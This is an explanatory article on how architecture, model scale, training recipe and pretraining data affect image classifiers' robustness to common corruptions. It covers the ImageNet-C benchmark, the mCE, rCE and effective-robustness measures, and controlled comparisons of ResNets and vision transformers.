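# How Architecture, Model Scale and Pretraining Data Affect the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers

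## Corruption error and the models it is measured on

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all strong classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, and researchers compare them mostly on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Outside such collections, pictures are often degraded by sensor noise in low light, poor focus, ice on the lens, fog or file compression. Researchers call these degradations common corruptions, and a network with good accuracy on clean photographs can lose half of it on corrupted ones. Some networks lose far less than others because of differences in their design, size and training images.

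An adversarial perturbation, the better-known weakness of neural networks, is a change to an image's pixels, often too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes to make one particular classifier give a wrong label. Common corruptions such as fog are not aimed at any classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) therefore defines corruption robustness as an average and adversarial robustness as a minimum. Corruption robustness is $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$, the probability that classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ to a corrupted image $c(x)$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions. Adversarial robustness is $\min_{\|\delta\|<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, the same probability under the worst change $\delta$ whose size is below a small bound $b$. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other.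 For example, the paper includes adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks that other researchers had already bypassed, but it still cut by 41% the rate at which a network changed its prediction between nearly identical frames of ordinary noise, blur and weather.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the test that most of the literature uses. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images under 15 types of corruption, each at five severities from light to strong, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. The types fall into four groups:

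- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

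The grouping of corruptions varies slightly between papers. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classifies brightness as a digital corruption rather than a weather one, so a "weather" average may cover four corruption types in one paper and three in another.

Algorithms generate all the corruptions, with some randomness where possible, so no two images get the same fog. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG artifacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruption types, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. They supply four extra types for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

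Spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image, helps explain why one remedy rarely fixes every kind of corruption. Fur and grass are high-frequency patterns, while the outline of a bus is a low-frequency one. Pixel noise overwhelms the high frequencies, where photographs hold little energy, and blur removes them. A filter that removes noise therefore tends to remove detail too. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising filter on the images before classification, the network's overall error score on ImageNet-C rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest, plausibly, that the filter stripped fine detail from images that had no noise.

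### CE, mCE and rCE

Raw error rates are awkward to average, since fog hides an object far more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that started the deep-learning era in image recognition. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error, in percent, is

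$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the plain average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

$$\mathrm{rCE}^f_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

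Hendrycks and Dietterich call the average relative corruption error over the 15 corruption types "relative mCE", also written rCE. It measures how much accuracy a network loses under corruption, whatever its accuracy on clean images.

Here are invented error rates, in percent, for one corruption type.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
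| AlexNet | 40 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 400 |
| Network A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Network B | 5 | 22 | 35 | 48 | 60 | 70 | 235 |

Network A has a CE of 250/400, or 62.5. AlexNet's rise over its clean error is 400 − 5 × 40 = 200 and A's is 250 − 5 × 20 = 150, so A's rCE is 75. Network B has a better CE, 58.8, but its rise is 235 − 5 × 5 = 210, which gives it an rCE of 105, worse than AlexNet's 100. B makes no more mistakes than A at any severity, so it is the better choice for a foggy road. Its rCE is higher than A's because its clean error is 5, compared with 20 for A.

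Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives the corruption types different weights in mCE. Averaged over severities, AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of impulse-noise images and 56.5% of brightness images. One extra percentage point of error therefore raises CE by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.1 points for impulse noise.

### The network families

Convolutional networks slide small learned filters over the image, so a filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The usual reference point among them is ResNet, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A ResNet groups its layers into blocks and gives each block a shortcut that carries the input past the layers. A block with layers $F$ therefore turns $x$ into $F(x)+x$, and the layers learn only a correction to $x$. According to *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via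 K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), the shortcut also lets gradients, which training uses to update the weights, flow directly through very deep networks. The 50-layer ResNet-50 uses "bottleneck" blocks, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution combines information from neighboring positions, and another 1×1 convolution restores the number of channels.

The vision transformer (ViT) uses almost no convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to a sequence of image patches. The network cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each into a vector. Each layer applies self-attention, which updates every patch with a weighted mix of all the patches, using weights that depend on their content. The layer then passes each patch separately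 through a small network. An extra vector, the CLS token, gathers the information used to predict the label. Because little in this design is specific to images, ViTs need a lot of pretraining data. Names such as ViT-B/16 give the model's size (B, L and H have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters) and the patch width in pixels.

The computation needed to compare every patch with every other grows with the square of the number of patches, so it becomes very large at high resolution. Hierarchical transformers avoid this and borrow structure from convolutional networks. The best-known one, described in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts with patches of 4×4 pixels and applies attention only inside windows of 7×7 patches. A 224×224 image gives 3,136 such patches, and each attends to 49 of them, whereas under ViT's scheme it would attend to all 3,136. The next layer shifts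 the windows by about half their width, so that information crosses the old borders. Between stages the network merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring patches, and over four stages the resolution drops as it does in a ResNet.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) went in the opposite direction, building ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet-50 step by step to match Swin, without adding attention. The first step was to update the training recipe. The new recipe trained for 300 epochs (passes over the data) instead of the original 90, with a newer optimizer, a different learning-rate schedule, more regularization, and augmentations that mix, distort or partly erase the training images. This raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The architecture was then given a different distribution of blocks across stages, a first layer that cuts the image into 4×4 patches, 7×7 filters that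 each work on a single channel, fewer activation and normalization layers, and separate layers for reducing resolution. The resulting ConvNeXt reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for a Swin that needs a similar amount of computation. The training recipe accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained over the old ResNet-50, so comparing an old ResNet with a new transformer is a poor test of architecture.

Models can also differ in their pretraining data. Pretraining means training a network on a large dataset before adapting it to the target task. Common choices include the full ImageNet, known as ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22K, with some 13 to 14 million images, and JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared networks pretrained on each of these and on ordinary ImageNet.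 Fine-tuning then updates all the weights on the target task, usually with a small learning rate. The ConvNeXt team used one 80 times smaller than in pretraining. For their base-size model, pretraining on ImageNet-22K followed by fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 85.8%. A linear probe instead freezes the pretrained network and trains a single linear layer on its output, so the score depends on the features learned in pretraining.

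### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but rCE rose from 100 to 105.0. VGG-19, a convolutional network that is deeper than AlexNet and has no shortcuts, had an mCE of 88.9 and an rCE of 122.9. ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, had an mCE of 84.7 and an rCE of 103.9, so both networks also had a higher rCE than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explains most of the improvement in mCE and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

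The per-type figures for ResNet-50 are less uniform than the average.

| Corruption type | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 rCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
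| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

ResNet-50's CE is below 100 on all 15 corruption types, so it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on each. Its rCE ranges from 62 on brightness to 146 on elastic transformation, but part of that spread comes from small denominators. For example, AlexNet's error rises only 17 points from clean to JPEG-compressed images, so ResNet-50's rise of about 23 points gives an rCE of 132. Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error on that type and averaging over the types gives ResNet-50 an error of about 61% on corrupted images, up from 23.9% on clean ones. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 79%. The increase is therefore 37 points for ResNet-50 and 35 for AlexNet.

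Whether that counts as no progress depends on how much accuracy one expects a more accurate network to lose under corruption. Later work tries to settle this with effective robustness, the corruption accuracy above what clean accuracy predicts. The absolute numbers have improved a lot since then. *DINOv3* (August 2025) lists 19.6 on ImageNet-C, apparently as mCE, for a linear probe on a frozen transformer with seven billion parameters.

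### Why scores from different papers may not match

The 2019 ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, an average error of about 61% and a corruption accuracy of about 39%, all computed from the same predictions. Papers differ in which of these they report. Bhojanapalli and colleagues plot corruption accuracy, while *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both mCE and the un-normalized average error. Wang and colleagues collected published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods of making a ResNet-50 more robust, and only three have both an average error and an mCE.

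Multiplying an mCE by AlexNet's average error of 78.9% gives a rough average error, which can be used to check such tables. PRIME, one of the three methods, picks varied image transformations for training. Its mCE of 57.5 gives an error of about 45%, and the survey lists 45. AFA, another of the three, adds wave patterns to the training images. Its mCE of 68 gives an error of about 54%, but the survey lists 46.2. That figure is almost certainly an accuracy entered in the error column, since a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 68.0 in the survey's own benchmark has a corruption accuracy of 46.4%.

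Researchers who report mCE can differ in how they make the images and which AlexNet errors they divide by. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that earlier papers had used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and takes its AlexNet numbers from one of them. One likely source of such differences is the light JPEG compression in the official files, which researchers can skip if they re-create the corruptions in memory. Input size also varies. The DINOv3 probe used 512×512 images, while many older results used 224×224.

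Without extra pretraining data, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 68.0 in the survey's benchmark, compared with 76.7 in 2019. The survey's model also has a clean accuracy of 80.1%, four points higher than the 2019 model, and an rCE of 98.3 instead of 105.0. The architecture is the same, so the differences most likely come from the training recipe. The 8.7-point difference in mCE is larger than the eight-point gap that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

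## Separating corruption robustness from clean accuracy

A network that recognizes more clean photographs usually recognizes more foggy ones too, so a lower mCE may only mean that the network is a better classifier. This relationship probably misled the researchers in an earlier study, who found a correlation near 0.95 between a network's robustness across neighbouring video frames and its accuracy on images with altered brightness, hue or saturation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) controlled for clean accuracy and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. The paper suggests that clean accuracy had raised both scores in the earlier study, though the two studies also prepared their video data differently.

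### The trend line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of which they call standard, meaning trained without extra data or techniques aimed at robustness. They plotted each standard model's clean accuracy against its accuracy on a changed test set, fitted a line, and measured how far above or below the line the other models lay.

Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages eventually fails. The researchers therefore fitted the line on a logit scale, where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This maps 50% to 0, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6, which spreads out the high accuracies. For a model with clean accuracy $x$, the expected corruption accuracy is

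$$\beta(x)=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The effective robustness of model $f$ is the distance from that expectation:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corr}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big)$$

The paper reports accuracies for three models, along with their $\rho$ on corruptions. Subtracting $\rho$ from each model's corruption accuracy gives three points on the line, which put $a$ at about 1.41 and $b$ at about −1.85. The line then predicts that a standard network with ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 76.1% gets about 45% of corrupted images right, and one with 85% clean accuracy gets about 64%. ResNet-50 gets 41.6%, so its effective robustness is about −3 points.

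So nine extra points of clean accuracy come with about 20 extra points of corruption accuracy, even without any special robustness. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images also shrinks along the line, from over 31 points to under 21, and rCE falls with it because it is calculated from that drop. A modern network can therefore have better mCE and rCE than ResNet-50 and still be only as robust as its clean accuracy predicts.

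Effective robustness can mislead in the other direction. Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial attacks that trains a network on images with added Gaussian noise. In tests by Taori and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with the heaviest noise had 53.1% clean accuracy and 34.9% corruption accuracy. The line gives about 16% corruption accuracy at that clean accuracy, so the network's effective robustness is about +19 points. But the same network trained without noise did better on both kinds of image, with 75.7% and 41.8%. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images compared with the same model before the intervention, which here is −6.8 points. They consider an intervention useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

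### Where the line fits poorly

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, to test how general such lines are. Much of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which gives nearly the same plot as a logit scale.

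R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. It was 0.99 for fog and about 0.94 or higher for brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur and elastic transformation. On fog, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line. R² was only 0.44 for Gaussian noise, and some other corruptions showed no linear trend.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why noise is different. Suppose there are two classes, each a Gaussian cloud with covariance $\Sigma$, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

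$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative curve. On the probit scale, accuracy is just the fraction in the brackets, the ratio of signal to spread. If a corruption multiplies the whole covariance by a constant, it divides every classifier's ratio by the same number, and all the classifiers stay on one straight line. White noise of variance $s^2$ instead adds $s^2\theta^\top\theta$ under the square root, and that amount depends on the classifier's weights.

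Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can differ in their robustness to noise. In an invented example, classifier A relies on a feature with signal 2 and variance 1, and classifier B on a feature with signal 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ratio of signal to standard deviation is 2 for both, so both have 97.7% clean accuracy. After noise with variance 0.04 is added, A's ratio falls to 1.96 and its accuracy to 97.5%, while B's ratio falls to 0.89 and its accuracy to 81%. The faint high-frequency detail in photographs behaves like B's feature.

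In a test of this idea, adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. Many corruptions also follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, though the paper doesn't explain why. The problem is therefore probably milder on ImageNet, but a model's effective robustness to noise still deserves more suspicion than its effective robustness to fog.

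Models with nearly the same clean accuracy can still differ in their average accuracy over many corruptions. In tests by Taori and colleagues, two standard convolutional networks, Xception and Wide ResNet-101, both have 78.8% to 78.9% clean accuracy, but Xception classifies 51.7% of corrupted images correctly and Wide ResNet-101 classifies 48.2%. An effective robustness of three points is therefore within the range of ordinary models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relation between clean and shifted accuracy can even become nearly inverse when models memorise noisy training data.

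### Four models at about 85% clean accuracy

Comparing models that have the same clean accuracy mostly avoids relying on a fitted line. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues contains four very different networks with clean accuracies between 85.1% and 85.5%. MViTv2-L is a hierarchical transformer that pools patches inside its attention layers, and VOLO-D3 is a transformer with an extra kind of attention for local detail. Another is a ViT pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images from the web.

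| Model | Parameters (millions) | Extra pretraining data | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2-L | 218 | none | 85.1 | 67.2 | 41.9 | 53.5 |
| VOLO-D3 | 86 | none | 85.2 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 63.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | LAION-2B | 85.2 | 60.3 | 50.3 | 72.3 |

The trend line rises by only about one point between 85.1% and 85.5% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the seven-point spread in corruption accuracy. Size does not seem to be the main reason either. MViTv2-B has 51 million parameters and a clean accuracy of only 84.2%, but its corruption accuracy of 65.3% is higher than that of the three models with 86 to 89 million parameters. However, this comparison does not isolate a cause because the four models also differ in training recipe and pretraining data. Separating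 these factors requires networks trained with the same recipe.

mCE and rCE rank the four models in the same order, but the gap between VOLO-D3 and ConvNeXt-B is 0.2 points in mCE and 4.2 in rCE. Their average accuracy losses are almost the same, 22.5 points for VOLO-D3 and 22.4 for ConvNeXt-B, so the larger gap in rCE must come from how rCE weights the corruption types. AlexNet loses 13 points of accuracy on brightness and 49 on impulse noise, so one extra point of error adds 7.7 to a model's rCE on brightness and 2.0 on impulse noise. ConvNeXt-B presumably makes more of its errors on the types where AlexNet loses little.

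Where clean accuracy differs, the two measures can point in opposite directions:

- ResNet-50 has an mCE of 68.0 and DenseNet-121, a smaller convolutional network, has 72.1, so ResNet-50 looks more robust. But their rCEs are 98.3 and 93.2, which favours DenseNet-121. ResNet-50 has 4.5 points more clean accuracy and only 3.2 points more corruption accuracy.
- ConvNeXt-B and the larger ConvNeXt-L, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, get exactly the same share of corrupted images right, 63.2%. Their mCEs are nearly equal, at 47.1 and 47.0. ConvNeXt-L has the worse rCE, 69.6 against 67.5, only because it is 0.8 points better on clean images.

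mCE is the more useful of the two for choosing a network to put in a camera, but it does little to explain why one network beats another. Better accuracy on clean images can raise rCE, as it does for ConvNeXt-L, and can also lower effective robustness. Effective robustness also depends on which models are included in the fit.

### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Data augmentation randomly changes training images, and if the changes resemble the test corruptions, the score partly reflects training on those corruptions. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise, altered contrast, motion blur or JPEG artifacts, all of which are in ImageNet-C, and its effective robustness on corruptions was 13.3 points. The best result outside the low-accuracy models trained against adversarial attacks was 14.2 points, for a ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation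 methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. By effective robustness alone, training on some of the test's corruption types looks about as good as the best general method available in 2020.

Training on one type of corruption mostly improves robustness to that type. A network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1% of its accuracy on such images, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but it did no better on video frames. Taori and colleagues found some transfer between corruption types, but overall their networks were robust only to the type they were trained on.

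Standard recipes contain milder forms of the same overlap. Two widely used augmentation methods, AutoAugment and RandAugment, both change brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. The choice between them can matter a lot. With AutoAugment, EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, has 84.3% clean accuracy and 62.8% corruption accuracy, which puts it exactly on the trend line. With RandAugment it has 84.7% and 69.1%, about five points above the line. The architecture is identical, so anyone who used only the second version in a comparison would credit EfficientNet with robustness that came from its training. The smaller EfficientNet-B5 gains just one point from the same switch, so no fixed correction would work. Taori and colleagues also count all of these networks as standard models, so the line itself already includes some augmentation of this kind.

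ConvNeXt is affected too, and its entry on the ImageNet-C leaderboard carries a flag for augmentations that overlap with the test corruptions.

Pretraining data can unintentionally cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues point out that images collected from the web, such as those in LAION-2B, may already include the kinds of degradation that ImageNet-C tests. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images from their web pretraining images. This keeps the network from training on the test photographs, but it doesn't remove blurry or heavily compressed pictures of other things.

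### Preprocessing, adaptation and input resolution

Small differences in how researchers produce the corrupted images can change a conclusion. Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions twice, once with the official JPEG-compressed ImageNet-C files and once with images they corrupted in memory. They measured the correlation across models between effective robustness to each corruption and effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. For defocus blur, the correlation was 0.39 with the official files and −0.04 with the in-memory version.

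How researchers adapt a pretrained network to its task also matters. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, when tested on new photographs collected to match CIFAR-10. ImageNet networks used without fine-tuning fell on a different line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. On photographs from wildlife cameras, fine-tuned networks had their own line, which also depended on the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. These tests involved natural changes in the photographs, not corruptions, so they only suggest that a linear probe and a fine-tuned copy of one network may have different effective robustness on ImageNet-C. Nearly all the existing networks with extra pretraining data that Wang and colleagues tested are fine-tuned, whereas the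 ImageNet-C scores in the DINOv2 and DINOv3 papers come from linear probes.

The tables by Wang and colleagues do not list input resolution. A larger input usually raises clean accuracy, but it does not necessarily help on corrupted images. In the results by Taori and colleagues, FixRes, which adapts a trained network to larger test images, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0% but lowered its corruption accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%.

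The official ImageNet-C images measure 224×224 pixels, so a network with a larger input receives enlarged copies. These contain no new detail, but a vision transformer cuts them into more patches. DINOv2's largest network, ViT-g, has about 1.1 billion parameters and uses patches of 14×14 pixels. At 224 pixels it gets 256 patches per image, and at 448 pixels it gets 1,024, each covering a quarter as much of the image. Oquab and colleagues had partly prepared the network for larger inputs by increasing the resolution to 518×518 for a short period at the end of pretraining.

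The DINOv2 paper reports an ImageNet-C score of 28.2 for its ViT-g with a linear probe at 224 pixels, while the DINOv3 paper reports 24.1 for the same model at 448 pixels. Resolution probably explains most of the difference, although the two teams also trained separate probes. DINOv3's own network scores 19.6, so its advantage is 8.6 points when each network's score comes from its own paper and 4.5 points when both come from the DINOv3 paper.

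## Convolutional networks compared with vision transformers

In 2021 several research groups reported that vision transformers lose less accuracy on corrupted images than convolutional networks. Most of them compared publicly available trained networks, which differ in size, training recipe and pretraining data as well as architecture. Other researchers therefore trained both kinds of network under the same conditions, or replaced older ResNets with modern convolutional networks, and most of the transformers' advantage disappeared.

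### Downloaded checkpoints

In *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021) tested twenty checkpoints on ImageNet-C: four convolutional networks, fourteen transformers and two MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but it passes information between patches through small fully connected networks instead of attention. Swin-L, a large transformer, had the best (lowest) score at 34.6, while ResNet-50 scored 65.5. The paper calls these scores mCE, but they are error rates at severities 2 and 5 only, without the usual division by AlexNet's error rates. Dividing them by AlexNet's score of 83.2 on the same scale gives about 42 for Swin-L and 79 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure is close to its standard mCE of 76.7.

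Swin-L has 197 million parameters and 85.9% clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 has 26 million and 76.0%, so the gap between them is weak evidence about architecture. DeiT-Tiny, a ViT trained on ImageNet alone with strong data augmentation, is a better test. It has five million parameters and only 71.9% clean accuracy, yet its score of 60.1 beats ResNet-50's. The training recipes still differ, because the ResNet-50 most likely used the older one without strong augmentation. Scores also varied among the transformers. DeiT-Small scored better than Swin-Tiny (47.8 against 50.7), although Swin-Tiny had higher clean accuracy.

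*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViT with a stronger baseline, BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but their optimizers differed and only ViT used dropout (randomly switching off units during training). ViT-L/16, with 305 million parameters, had an mCE of 45.5, while a BiT model with 388 million had 58.3. The paper lists their clean accuracies as 85.2% and 84.7%, respectively. ViT did better than BiT on the corruptions at severity 5, except contrast.

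However, the match in clean accuracy is doubtful, because Paul and Chen took those figures from the papers that introduced the networks. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, measured a clean accuracy of 82.9% for a ViT-L/16. They probably used the same checkpoint as Paul and Chen, since they measured an mCE of 45.46 and Paul and Chen measured 45.45. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, measured a clean accuracy of 78.2% for a BiT of the same type as Paul and Chen's. The original papers probably reported higher figures because they used larger images. For these two lower accuracies, the trend line from Taori and colleagues predicts a gap of about ten points in corruption accuracy, and the measured gap in mCE also corresponds to about ten points. Clean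 accuracy could therefore explain the whole difference, if Pinto and colleagues' figure for BiT also holds under the conditions of Paul and Chen's corruption tests.

Benz and colleagues measured clean and corruption accuracy themselves, so their comparison is easier to interpret. Their ViT-B/16 had 81.4% clean accuracy and 58.9% corruption accuracy, compared with 81.2% and 52.0% for a ResNet-50. The trend line predicts 55% to 56% corruption accuracy for both, so the ViT is about three points above it and the ResNet three or four below. But the ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the ResNet-50 was a "semi-weakly supervised" model pretrained on Instagram images and their hashtags. Benz and colleagues say that it is nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture when comparing public checkpoints.

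They suggest spatial frequency as an explanation. When they removed high frequencies from the test images, accuracy fell more steeply for the convolutional networks than for the ViTs. Removing low frequencies hurt the ViTs most. A network that depends on fine detail should do badly under pixel noise. However, ViT's lead was larger on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise, so frequency is at best part of the reason.

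### Training ResNets and transformers alike

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with DeiT-S (about 22 million). They trained both networks themselves for 100 epochs, using only ImageNet.

The researchers first trained ResNet-50 with the old recipe of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that dropped tenfold every 30 epochs, and weight decay as the only regularization. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, and three augmentations. RandAugment applies random image transformations, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. They dropped three other regularizers from DeiT's usual recipe, which would have over-regularized such a short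 run. The two networks reached almost equal clean accuracy.

Bai and colleagues also call their corruption score mCE, but their scores are probably plain average error rates on corrupted images. Their ordinary ResNet-50 gets 57.9, which is close to its usual error rate of about 61% on those images and far from its usual mCE of 76.7.

| Network | Recipe | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption score |
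|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | old ResNet recipe | 100 | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | same recipe as DeiT-S | 100 | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | best recipe found | 100 | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | shortened DeiT recipe | 100 | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50 | full DeiT recipe | 300 | 78.1 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | full DeiT recipe | 300 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | full DeiT recipe | 300 | 79.9 | 42.8 |
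| ResNet-200 | full DeiT recipe | 300 | 82.1 | 40.8 |
| DeiT-B | full DeiT recipe | 300 | 81.8 | 38.0 |

The team searched for the best ResNet-50 training recipe by changing one element at a time. A cosine schedule lowered the score from 57.9 to 56.9. Switching to AdamW raised it to 59.3, so they went back to SGD. Adding RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix together gave 54.0, and leaving out CutMix gave 52.3. Some of that gain may come from RandAugment's overlap with ImageNet-C, but DeiT-S was also trained with RandAugment.

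The better recipe therefore closed 5.6 points of a 9.9-point gap, but it also lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by a point. On the trend line, a point of clean accuracy at this level corresponds to about two points of corruption accuracy, so this loss accounts for roughly half of the remaining 4.3 points.

The 300-epoch runs allow a more direct comparison. DeiT-S's score was three points lower (better) than that of ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters and nearly the same clean accuracy. DeiT-B's score was 2.8 points lower than ResNet-200's. Three points is the best estimate here of the gap between a ViT and a ResNet of equal clean accuracy, but it may be too high because these ResNets used DeiT's recipe unchanged. In the 100-epoch tests, ResNet-50 did 3.3 points worse with that recipe than with its best one.

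### The case for self-attention

Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture. Part of their evidence comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S scored 54.2, much worse than its teacher's 48.0. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 scored 49.3, better than its teacher's 55.6. Each student scored close to ordinary networks of its own architecture, so the gap does seem to come from the architecture.

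To isolate the effect of attention, Bai and colleagues built a hybrid of about 21 million parameters by feeding the output of a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find hard, and by 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, where style transfer replaces the original textures. They cite no gain for it on ImageNet-C, so this experiment gives little support to the claim about corruptions.

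A transformer also differs from a ResNet in its activation functions, normalization and first layer. In the same paper's adversarial tests, the activation function alone was enough to explain the gap in robustness between DeiT-S and ResNet-50. After adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data, DeiT-S withstood a strong attack on 40.3% of images and ResNet-50 on 32.3%. With the transformer's smoother activation function, GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%.

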